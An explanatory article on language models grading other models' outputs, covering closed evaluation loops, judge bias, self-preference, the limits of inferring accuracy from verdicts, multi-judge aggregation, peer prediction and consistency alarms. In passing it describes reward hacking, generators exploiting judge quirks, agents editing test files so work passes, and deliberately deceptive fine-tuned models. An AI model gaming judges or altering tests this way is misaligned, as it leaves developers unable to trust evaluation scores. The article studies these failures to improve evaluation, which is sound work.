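# When AI systems grade AI outputs: closed evaluation loops and the loss of an independent reference

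## How an evaluation loop works and what a reference signal does

In an evaluation loop, one system produces outputs, another scores them, and the scores affect what happens next. People once did most of the scoring for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Language models now do much of it, in public benchmarks, in training and inside software agents. Such a loop can correct its own mistakes only if something in it can show that a score is wrong.

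Suppose a developer wants a model that answers questions about the research literature on solar cells. One question asks for the median efficiency of the lead-free cells reported in 2020. The model writes eight fluent answers with different numbers. A second model scores each answer out of ten. The developer keeps the two highest-scoring answers, trains the first model on them, and goes on to the next question.

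The first model is the *generator*, whose outputs are graded, and the second is the *judge*. The judge's mark is a *proxy score*, which stands in for a *true label*, a verdict on that one answer that comes from a *reference signal*. A reference signal is evidence about whether the answer is right that neither the generator nor the judge produced or can alter. In this story, the published measurements could serve as the reference signal, since anyone who has them can compute the median, but nobody consults them. The judge's scores shape later outputs and no reference signal enters, so this is a *closed loop*.

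The eight answers differ because a language model works by sampling. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples, here the two best-marked answers. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, so that text like the examples becomes more likely. *Reinforcement learning* uses a numerical reward instead of examples to copy. The model samples answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less so. The reward is the procedure's only information about quality. If a confident tone raises the judge's mark, training reinforces that tone just as it reinforces correct arithmetic. *Reward hacking* means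 raising the reward without achieving what the developer meant it to measure.

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested something close to the solar-cell case, without the training step. It used 755 questions whose answers a database query can compute from 45,441 records of perovskite solar cells. An open model, Qwen3-14B, answered each question under six set-ups, which ranged from memory alone to direct access to the database, and three judges marked the resulting 4,530 answers right or wrong. With the computed answer in its prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the true label 99.4% of the time and accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers. Without the computed answer, it matched the label 84.9% of the time and accepted 11.1% of the wrong answers. This drop is worse than it looks, because only 20.4% of the answers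 were correct and a judge that rejected everything would have matched 79.6% of the labels. Adding the material that the generator had retrieved raised the match only to 86.1%, because eight passages are too few to determine a median that depends on dozens or hundreds of papers.

The percentage of outputs on which judge and true label coincide is the *agreement rate*. It needs a companion, *judge bias*, which is the average proxy score minus the average true score for a given generator. For right-or-wrong verdicts, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write it as

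judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

where b is the share of outputs that are truly right, p is the probability that the judge accepts a right output, and q is the probability that it rejects a wrong one. The first term measures wrong answers let through and the second measures right answers thrown out, so the two can cancel. They did for Claude when it had the retrieved material. It accepted 8.9% of the wrong answers and rejected 33.2% of the right ones, each kind of mistake moved the total by about seven points, and the accuracy it reported came out at 20.8% against a true 20.4%. Anyone who looked only at the total would have thought the judge excellent. A developer who trained on its individual verdicts would have discarded a third of the good answers.

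### Judging formats, and why judges spread

In the simplest format, the judge gives each answer a mark out of ten. This takes one call to the judge per answer, though the marks may shift when the developer changes the judge model. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. This makes small differences easier to catch, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, and the order of the two answers can affect the verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, sampled two answers to each question from the same model, GPT-3.5, and had GPT-4 compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. They proposed asking the judge twice, with the order swapped, and counting a win only if it picked the same answer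 both times.

A rubric replaces the overall impression with written criteria. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) use a rubric for AI-written news answers. The judge sorts every cited source into one of six types and flags state-controlled outlets, and a fixed formula then turns those decisions into a score from 0 to 100. Any of these formats can also include a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) formalises this set-up by defining the verdict as a function of the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer. An ideal judge in this set-up marks by the reference it receives.

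AI judges became common because human grading is slow and expensive, and because early evidence suggested that a model could replace a human grader with no apparent loss. MT-Bench, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 80 two-turn questions. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human graders on 85% of the first-turn votes, while the humans agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

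That result shows less than its later reputation suggests. The graders reported which answer they preferred, so the study measured agreement with preferences, and only indirectly with facts. Agreement ranged from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality, so the judge was least reliable on the close comparisons that people most need help with. Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge with an 85% agreement rate can be biased by up to 15 percentage points in either direction.

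One table in the MT-Bench paper already showed that a judge's score and a score against a fixed answer key can change by very different amounts. Fine-tuning a small LLaMA model on about 3,000 conversations raised the average mark GPT-4 gave it from 2.74 to 5.95 out of ten. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on the full set of conversations instead raised the MMLU score to 47.1, but GPT-4's mark only to 6.00. Zheng and colleagues concluded that developers should use both judged and fixed-answer benchmarks.

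### Two tests of independence

Evidence can serve as a reference signal to the extent that it is independent of the generator. Full independence requires that the signal's errors not have the same causes as the generator's errors, and that the generator have no way to change the signal. Few real signals fully meet both conditions.

A chemist who misremembers a value usually does so for reasons unrelated to the model, although both may have learned the error from the same textbook. The judge can still influence an expert's labels, depending on how they are collected. When a human grader in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the grader GPT-4's verdict. The graders called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Labels collected after graders have seen the verdict are no longer independent of the judge. To prevent this,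 Goldfarb and colleagues, whose company builds judges of this kind, have experts label first, without access to one another's labels. If the judge then disagrees with the labels, the developers adjust only the judge. Two experts who worked this way agreed well on the type of a source (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and less well on state control (0.69). The company concedes that expert consensus is not objective truth and that another panel might have set different labels.

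A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a known input and checks the result, so persuasive prose has no effect on it. But a test can contain its author's mistakes. If the generator wrote both the code and the test, one misreading of the task can put the same mistake in both, and the test will pass. An agent with permission to edit the test file can also change the outcome directly. For questions with a definite answer, *SLMJury* (2026) uses a cleaner method, in which a program extracts the final answer, compares it with a stored key, and withholds the result from the judge.

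A proof checker comes closest to passing both tests. It verifies that every line of a formal proof follows from the lines before it, but not that the formal statement matches the question someone asked. If the generator translated the question into a formal statement and got it wrong, the checker will still accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

Sales figures can serve as a reference signal for a language model that writes advertisements. Customers do not share the model's gaps in knowledge, so common causes of error are a minor concern, but the advertisements are meant to influence the same sales figures used to evaluate them. Sales are a fair measure of whether people bought the product but a poor measure of whether the advertisement was honest, since a misleading advertisement may sell very well. Sales figures are also slow to arrive, and prices and seasons affect them too.

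A generator can influence a judge from another company through the text it submits, even though it cannot change the judge's weights. Shared influences on the two models are also hard to rule out when companies train on much of the same public writing. A different product name is weak evidence of independence, since *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges favoured their own outputs, a tendency known as *self-preference*, and also favoured outputs from other models in their family.

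When a model grades its own answers, the generator and the judge fail for the same reasons, because the gap that produced a wrong answer is still there during grading. In the solar-cell experiment, Qwen3-14B wrote the answers and was also one of the judges. Without the answer key, it accepted 67.9% of the wrong answers it had written from memory alone. It ranked the memory-only set-up first of the six, although that set-up was right on only 4.2% of the questions. Using the same model in both roles cannot be the whole explanation, because the smaller Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of the same wrong answers. It is unclear from these data whether a judge accepts wrong answers because it is related to the generator or because it is weak.

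*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) goes further, arguing that when a language model evaluates language-model output, it supports one judgment with another of the same kind, so the justification is circular and no improvement to the judge can fix it. The argument has some force as a claim about proof, but it goes too far as a claim about usefulness, because Claude without the answer key still separated right answers from wrong ones well above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.557, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A proxy can therefore be quite informative, though measuring how informative it is requires something other than the proxy.

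### What the verdict changes

In a benchmark, the verdict changes a published score and leaves the model as it was, but developers and buyers choose models by their ranking, so the score still affects later outputs through those choices. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes Arena-Hard as a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each model's answer with a baseline answer from a different version of GPT-4. A reference signal for human preference entered at the design stage, so this loop is less closed than it sounds. The 500 prompts came from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, and the designers compared the benchmark's results with those votes.

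In training, the judge's verdict changes the model's weights. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, note that pairs of answers labeled for relative quality have proved useful as training signals, and *FairJudge* (2026) describes model judges as a working method for both evaluation and preference-based training. If the judge rewards a behavior in error, that behavior remains in the generator even after a developer retires the judge. A reward that comes from the model's own outputs, votes, confidence or verdicts is a *self-assigned reward*.

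In an agent, a language model that works through a task in steps using software tools, the judge's verdict determines whether the model continues, retries or stops. The model's weights do not change, so a bad verdict usually does harm only within one task, though some actions are hard to undo. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports experiments on a simplified version of this loop, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash gives feedback to the smaller model that wrote the response. A published checking program scores the results on an instruction-following test with 1,080 responses, and an answer key scores them on 300 school mathematics problems. The feedback loop is closed, and the reference signal is used only to measure the results from outside it. This is a good way to test whether a judge's feedback helps, but it requires a checking program or an answer key, which people who turn to a model judge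 often lack.

Without an independent reference signal, it is hard to tell whether a system's outputs have improved or just score better with the judge. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes a pipeline that writes exam questions and optimises them against a model judge. Other competent judges do not reproduce that judge's verdicts, and they agree with one another no more than they agree with it. The paper acknowledges that some of the gains may come from exploiting the judge's quirks.

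### How a loop closes by degrees

Developers rarely remove every reference signal at once. The loop closes in stages, as models start to produce the verdicts, then the reference answers, and then the questions.

MT-Bench's evaluation loop was already partly closed. People wrote the questions, but the judge, GPT-4, wrote the "reference" answers used to grade mathematics. Zheng and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4 would approve wrong solutions to problems it could solve when asked separately. It was better at producing correct answers than at recognising them, the reverse of the *generation-verification gap* that developers who use judges often hope for. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then placed its solution in the grading prompt. Grading failures fell from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. The grading improved without outside evidence because the model now used knowledge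 that the candidate answers had previously kept it from using. The method cannot help with problems that GPT-4 gets wrong on its own.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested whether models rank higher on tests they write themselves, both when they grade the answers and when they don't. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 passages per language for a translation test, and all three then translated them. The researchers measured bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests, so a negative number means the model's own test favoured it. When the models only wrote the passages and an unrelated scoring program graded the translations, the averages for translation into English were −0.124 for Gemini, −0.239 for GPT-4.1 and −0.093 for Claude. When each model also did the grading, the averages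 were −0.261, −0.294 and −0.550, and every model ranked itself first.

Part of the effect comes from the questions. When the models were asked to write a passage together with its reference translation, they produced passages that were easier for them to translate, perhaps because they left out material they could not handle. The study is limited by treating the ranking by the other two models as the truth, since those models have biases too. It also uses languages such as Bemba and Aymara, in which the models write repetitively and in a distinctive style. Xu and colleagues expect a smaller effect in languages the models handle well, or when a much stronger model tests weaker ones.

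The evaluation loop is almost closed in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 Mini wrote 57,750 engineering questions with reference answers, which no human verified, and GPT-5.1 rated the quality of a random tenth. Seven models then answered a sample of the questions, and three judges from three companies made 115,962 judgments.

The team defends its evaluation against the charge of circularity with three arguments. Errors in the reference answers affect all models equally and leave the ranking intact. The question-writer, the models under test and the judges share no training pipeline. Finally, strong models would contradict a false reference answer and lose marks, but the three strongest scored 3 or below on only 1.7% of items, which the team takes as an upper bound on the share of false reference answers.

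None of these arguments quite holds. A false reference answer penalises models that get the question right and rewards those that repeat the mistake, so it doesn't affect all models equally. OpenAI developed the question-writer, one of the judges and the top-ranked model, GPT-5, which makes the claim of separate pipelines hard to accept as it stands. The 1.7% figure depends on the strong models correctly answering questions that GPT-5 Mini got wrong. If the models have *correlated errors*, meaning they make mistakes on the same items more often than chance predicts, the strong models will repeat the false answer and get full marks, and the item will look sound. The figure therefore sets a limit only on errors that the strong models do not share. Naser and colleagues plan to include a small set of human-verified answers in the next version.

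## What verdicts alone can and cannot reveal about accuracy

A judge computes its verdict from two things, the text it reads and the parameters that training gave it. Information theory sets a limit on the result of any such computation, the *data processing inequality*. Write T for the truth about an output, O for the text in front of the judge (the question and the output), θ for the judge's parameters and V for the verdict. Then

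I(T; V) ≤ I(T; O, θ)

I(T; V) is the mutual information between T and V, which measures how much knowing V reduces uncertainty about T. It is zero if the two are independent, and it cannot exceed one bit when T has only two values, right and wrong. The inequality holds because anyone who already has O and θ learns nothing more about T from V. V could add only the outcome of the random draw the model uses to pick its words, and that draw has nothing to do with the truth. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a version without probabilities, in which a judge that cannot tell two cases apart has to treat them alike.

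*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* describes a judge that lacked the text it needed. A user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in any of three runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed to one that gave a price range per square foot. The same paper tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a set of benchmarks with human labels for factual support. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items left alone, so chance is 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing document.

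A judge can still have information that the generator lacks. The judge's parameters are on the right-hand side of the inequality, and training may have put that information there. A judge trained on the perovskite records could reject a wrong median from a generator trained without them. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tries to use this difference. A second model processes the first model's answer without generating any text, and a formula turns the second model's output probabilities into a signal of correctness.

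The limit is tighter when one model both answers and grades. Its output derives from its parameters and the question, so its verdict on that output cannot contain more information about the truth than those two did. Likewise, in a closed loop of any length, every new output, verdict and set of retrained weights derives from the starting models, the questions and some random draws, so the loop never holds more information about the truth than it started with. The loop may still get better at its task, because the inequality applies to all the information present, however much computing it would take to use.

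In practice, verdicts often fall well short of the limit. A judge that puts a probability of 0.51 on "yes" will often give the same answer as one that puts 0.99 on it. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that this one-bit verdict discards most of what the probabilities could contribute to ranking the outputs. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) examined the internal activations of 64 open models on 14 datasets. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads these activations, scored 0.846 at predicting the preferred answer. It still scored 0.686 after the researchers removed the influence of surface features such as length and position, compared with 0.507 when the labels were shuffled. A judge can therefore hold the information needed for the right verdict and still give the wrong one. But a probe has to be trained on labels, so someone who has only the verdicts cannot build one.

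### One judge, two worlds

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a generator's outputs. In one world, 80% of the outputs are correct and the judge is perfect. In another, only 60% are correct, and the judge passes 95% of the correct ones and 57.5% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 outputs, the counts are:

| | Correct, passed | Correct, rejected | Wrong, passed | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 800 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
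| Second world | 570 | 30 | 230 | 170 |

In both worlds the developer sees 800 passes and 200 rejections, and cannot tell from the verdicts alone which world they are in. In the first world, the agreement rate is 100%, judge bias is zero, and the verdict carries 0.72 bits of information about the truth. In the second, the agreement rate is 74%, judge bias is 20 percentage points, and the verdict carries 0.16 bits.

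With b for the share of right outputs, and p and q for the judge's success rates on right and wrong ones, as before,

pass rate = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q)

This is one equation with three unknowns. Collecting a million more verdicts would measure the left-hand side very precisely but still not determine the unknowns on the right. Statisticians say that b is *not identifiable* from the verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluation pipelines nevertheless treat verdicts as the truth, or apply rough fixes such as combining several prompts, without modelling the judge's error rates.

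More judges do not solve the problem by themselves. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that if the models' errors may depend on one another in any way, the true share of right outputs could be anything from 0 to 100%, however many models are used and however many versions of the question each one answers. This is because the models could produce exactly the same mixture of verdicts for right outputs as for wrong ones, in which case every possible share would fit the data equally well.

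That supposition is hard to exclude, even though it makes the judges worthless. Chen and colleagues show that assuming right outputs get at least as many passes as wrong ones changes nothing, because the two could still get equally many. They also prove that any method that always yields an interval, and whose 95% confidence intervals hold without further assumptions, must return the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time, no matter how large the sample.

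Information about the judge beyond its verdicts can narrow the range. Suppose an earlier test against true labels showed that the judge accepts at least 90% of right outputs and rejects at least 60% of wrong ones. If it now passes 80% of outputs, the bounds in the same paper put the share that are actually right between 67% and 89%. This range is still wide, but it rules out the second world.

### What several judges add

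There is a way to get accuracies out of verdicts alone, provided one is willing to assume something about how the judges err. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of doctors when nobody has the correct diagnoses. Each case has a hidden true label T, and each judge has its own probabilities of accepting a right output and rejecting a wrong one. The crucial assumption is that, once T is fixed, the judges' errors are independent:

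P(V₁, V₂, …, V_K | T) = P(V₁ | T) × P(V₂ | T) × … × P(V_K | T)

Under this assumption, any agreement beyond chance must come from the truth, since the judges have nothing else in common. The method needs three judges because two give fewer independent numbers than there are unknowns. Two judges produce four patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies give three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns (the share of right outputs and two error rates for each judge). Three judges give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

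A simplified case shows the method at work. Suppose that each judge is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs, and write a₁ for the first judge's accuracy and A₁₂ for how often the first two judges agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which with a little algebra gives

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Say the first and second judges agree on 74% of outputs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only the first judge:

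(2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2a₁ − 1 is 0.8, and the first judge is 90% accurate. The same steps, which use no true labels, give 80% and 70% for the other two judges.

But 0.64 has two square roots, so 2a₁ − 1 could also be −0.8, which would make the first judge 10% accurate and the others 20% and 30%. This second solution swaps the labels "right" and "wrong" on every output and fits the verdicts equally well. Assuming that the judges beat chance rules it out, but that assumption has to come from outside the verdicts. The full method also allows different error rates on right and wrong outputs. It usually starts from a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each judge's error rates against those labels, uses the error rates to improve the labels, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. This is an instance of the expectation-maximization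 algorithm.

Now suppose that two of three judges are copies of one model with 70% accuracy, and the third is an independent judge with 90% accuracy. The copies agree with each other on every output and with the third judge on 66% of them. The same formula then estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and the third judge's at 66%, because it treats the copies' shared mistakes as correct.

Real judges are rarely exact copies of one another, but Chen and colleagues think that independence is implausible for language models, which share training data, benchmarks and alignment procedures. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% and a plain majority vote scored 72.0% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Across four datasets, the method never beat the majority vote by more than 0.8 points.

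*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves with an example that adding judges does not always correct the errors that come from treating their votes as independent. Each hypothetical judge is more accurate than chance. Their votes are weakly correlated on wrong outputs and strongly correlated on right ones, where most judges usually vote "pass" but sometimes most vote "fail". A rule that assumes independence treats that collective "fail" as overwhelming evidence that the output is wrong, and it keeps making this mistake on a fixed share of items even with infinitely many judges. A rule that accounted for the dependence would treat a lopsided vote in either direction as evidence that the output is right, and its error rate would fall to zero as judges were added.

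They also fitted models of this dependence to the verdicts of six language models, without using labels. Compared with a weighted vote that assumes independence, this raised accuracy from 0.82 to 0.90 on judging relevance, from 0.72 to 0.79 on toxicity, and from 0.61 to 0.68 on summaries.

These gains are consistent with the proof that verdicts alone determine nothing, because the method also assumes a particular mathematical form for the dependence, and that form happened to suit these datasets. Verdicts can provide some evidence about such assumptions. Four judges produce 15 independent frequencies, more than the nine unknowns in Dawid and Skene's model, so the data may contradict the model's assumption of independence. But the data cannot show that a replacement assumption is true, because the same verdicts could come from judges who are all worthless. Showing that accuracy had gone up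 therefore required the datasets' labels.

### Peer prediction

Another approach gives judges a reason to report what they know. In *peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described in 2005, a judge earns a reward when its verdicts help predict those of other judges. The hope is that judges will find it easiest to agree on the truth.

Paying judges simply for matching one another would fail at once, since they could all pass everything. A better rule pays for the improvement in prediction:

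reward = log P(other judge's verdict | this judge's verdict) − log P(other judge's verdict)

If every output passes, the second judge's verdict is already certain, so the first judge's verdict doesn't help predict it and the reward is zero. On average, the reward equals the mutual information between the two verdicts.

Judges can still earn the reward with verdicts that carry no information about correctness. Suppose half the outputs are right and two judges are each 80% accurate, with independent errors. They agree 68% of the time, and their average reward is about 0.10 bits. Two other judges ignore the content and pass every output longer than the median. They always agree, and each earns a full bit, about ten times as much, even though their verdicts may have no relation to the truth.

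*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted the idea to language models, with participants answering a question instead of giving verdicts. A separate model, the "expert", estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The second participant's score is the rise in log-probability. If all the models share the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another, truthful answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant expects to gain by deviating alone, and no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score. A second theorem relaxes the assumption of shared beliefs but requires a large and varied pool of participants and experts.

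The judges that go by length are consistent with these theorems, which assume that each participant has one private answer and either reports it or garbles it by a fixed rule. By the data processing inequality, garbling cannot increase what that answer reveals about other answers. The theory leaves out any other feature, such as length, that participants could coordinate on, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover collusion.

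Some of the peer-prediction experiments are encouraging. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers lowered its accuracy on questions from 85 subjects. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. The result was better than with direct grading by a judge with seven billion parameters. Direct grading was worse than random guessing at telling truthful answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction worked across size gaps of more than a hundredfold. The proposed explanation is that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and so depends more on what the participants tell it, which means a misleading answer is penalized more.

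Detecting error is harder than detecting deception, however, and the results for it are weaker. The correlation between an answer's peer-prediction score and its correctness was 0.10 with the smallest expert and 0.19 with one of half a billion parameters, but it fell to −0.04 at three billion and −0.16 at seven billion. An ordinary judge of seven billion parameters reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to the statistic, which compares a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label, and they report a correlation of 0.50 between average scores and average accuracy by subject. This explains why the values are small, but not why two are negative. By subject, the correlation ranged from 0.82 in biology to −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer therefore has to know which expert to use and on which subjects. To choose the expert, they recommend a trial on a small set of tasks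 with true labels, which requires the reference signal that the method was meant to replace.

Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceptive participants in a group of four. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than truthful ones when one participant was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, truthful answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The protection therefore depends on the make-up of the group, which the scores alone do not show.

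### Logical consistency checks

Unlike agreement, disagreement between verdicts proves that at least one is wrong. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave different verdicts on 35% of the pairs when the order of the answers changed. At most one verdict on each of those pairs can be right, so GPT-4's average accuracy over the two orders was at most 82.5%. This conclusion requires no labels and no assumption about independence.

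*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a general method for finding every combination of scores that the observed verdicts allow. On a test of ten outputs, there are 286 possible combinations of correct passes, correct rejections and right outputs before any verdicts are known. If a judge passes four outputs and rejects six, only 35 remain. For instance, the judge cannot have made three correct passes and one correct rejection on a test with seven right outputs, because the three correct passes and five mistaken rejections would mean there were eight. The remaining combinations still range from a perfect score to zero, so this tally alone cannot show that a single judge made any mistakes.

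With two or more judges, the method can work as an alarm. The user sets a requirement, such as at least 70% correct on each type of item, and a program checks whether all the judges could meet it under each possible answer key. If no key allows it, at least one judge must be falling short, though the alarm cannot identify which. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), an earlier paper by Corrada-Emmanuel, emphasises that such an alarm has no false positives, provided that a correct answer key exists.

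Corrada-Emmanuel tried the alarm on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench. A panel of the benchmark's authors preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and declared 10 ties. GPT-4's counts were 4, 18 and 3. The later paper reports that any requirement above 46% would set off the alarm, but the counts show that it should go off only for requirements above two-thirds. If the true key had 6 first answers, 15 second answers and 4 ties, both graders could have been at least two-thirds correct on every type. A correctly computed alarm would therefore not have gone off at a 50% requirement, even though GPT-4 matched the majority of human experts on only about 14% of the ties.

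A finer check compares the judges item by item. Two judges might each choose the first answer ten times and declare ten ties, yet never agree on a single item. Their totals would match, but the item-by-item comparison would reveal the disagreement. Both checks remain valid when the judges' errors are correlated, because the method covers every logically possible pattern of error. However, it can never show that judges who agree are wrong.

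### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, *reliability* is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result on another run or with another judge, and *validity* is the extent to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. The Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 between Goldfarb's two experts showed that their labels were reliable. The judge that saw only the reply about the second floor was also reliable, since it gave the same verdict in all three runs, but that verdict was wrong.

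Verdicts are direct evidence about a judge's reliability. Poor reliability limits how accurate a judge can be, as GPT-4's reversals show, so a developer who finds a judge inconsistent also learns something about its validity. High reliability, however, does not guarantee any minimum level of accuracy.

More sophisticated methods have the same limit. Suppose three judges all respond to how confident an answer sounds, each making its own independent errors. Dawid and Skene's method would infer a hidden label from their verdicts and might estimate each judge's accuracy at 90%, but that label would be "sounds confident". Peer prediction would reward the judges for the same shared response, and consistency checks would not flag them if they rarely disagreed. Someone has to establish by other means that the judges are responding to correctness.

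Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on two sets of paired responses with preference labels. The judges' average accuracy was 92% on RewardBench and 71% on PKU-SafeRLHF. On both sets, they strongly tended to err on the same items, though some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. If the three are about equally accurate, the reported error correlations imply that any two of them agreed on roughly 94% of RewardBench and 84% of PKU-SafeRLHF. Someone who saw only the 84% agreement and assumed independent errors would estimate the judges' accuracy at 91%, about 20 points too high.

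## What logic and computing theory say about self-checking

Judges that agree may share a blind spot, and asking a judge what it cannot see may not help, even if it answers honestly. Mahran explains why with a model of perception that sorts all possible inputs into groups, where an agent cannot tell apart inputs in the same group. The model's main assumption is that the agent behaves the same way for every input in a group.

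In the paper's worked example, a judge reads solutions to a problem. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possible solutions. The judge looks only at the final answer, so it has ten groups, each with one valid and one flawed solution. Suppose someone shows it the two solutions that end in 7, one after the other, and asks each time whether it has missed anything. Write P(s) for what the judge perceives when it receives solution s. Its reply is some function g of what it perceives. Since P(valid, 7) = P(flawed, 7),

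g(P(valid, 7)) = g(P(flawed, 7))

whatever g is. The judge could truthfully reply that it never looks at the reasoning, and that would be worth knowing. But it would give the same reply both times, so the reply cannot reveal that these two solutions differ.

The argument requires the two inputs to arrive separately. A page that shows both is a third input, and the model doesn't restrict how the agent perceives it. Another agent in the example, which misreads 8 as 3, might notice that the two digits have different shapes if it saw them side by side. This may be one reason pairwise comparisons catch differences that separate marks miss. However, the agent isn't guaranteed to notice, and someone still has to choose which pairs to show.

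It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. Mahran counts copying as a form of perception, so a language model that can repeat its prompts word for word can tell any two of them apart. The theorem then places no limit on how well the language model could grade the text in those prompts. If it grades badly, it has failed to infer the right verdict from distinctions it can already make, and the partition model does not cover what an agent can infer.

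By the data processing inequality, a check adds no information, but it can still be useful because having information is different from being able to compute with it. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, so in the sense of information theory anyone who has the number already has all the information about them. Finding the factors, 83 and 97, still takes some trial and error, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

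### Gödel, Löb and Tarski

People often cite three theorems of mathematical logic as proof that no AI can evaluate itself. They concern formal theories, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, is one example. Because numbers can encode sentences and proofs, a theory of arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs. Let T be such a theory, with axioms that a program can list, and let Prov(P) be the sentence "T proves P".

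Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if T is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then T does not prove that T is consistent.

Löb's theorem: if T proves "Prov(P) → P", then T proves P.

Tarski's theorem: no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic.

Löb's theorem limits what a formal theory T can prove about its own reliability. The sentence "Prov(P) → P" means that if T proves P, then P is true. T can prove this sentence only if it already proves P, in which case the assurance is unnecessary.

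The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "Prov(L) → P". Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves Prov(L), since it can verify a proof step by step, and from L and Prov(L) it derives P. T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves Prov(L) → Prov(P). If T also proves Prov(P) → P, it can combine the two to get Prov(L) → P. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore P. Gödel's theorem follows when P is the false sentence 0 = 1. A theory that proved its own consistency would prove that Prov(0 = 1) is false, so it would prove Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 and hence, by Löb, 0 = 1.

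None of this rules out self-evaluation in the ordinary sense. The claim "This judge was right on 849 of these 1,000 answers" concerns a finite list. Given the answer key, a short program can check it, and Peano arithmetic can prove it if it is true. A closed loop has no answer key, which is a separate problem from the limits Gödel's theorem describes.

The theorems also allow formal theories to express and prove a good deal about themselves. Peano arithmetic proves the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms, and it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. Tarski's theorem rules out only a single definition of truth for all sentences of arithmetic, and grading answers about solar cells does not require one.

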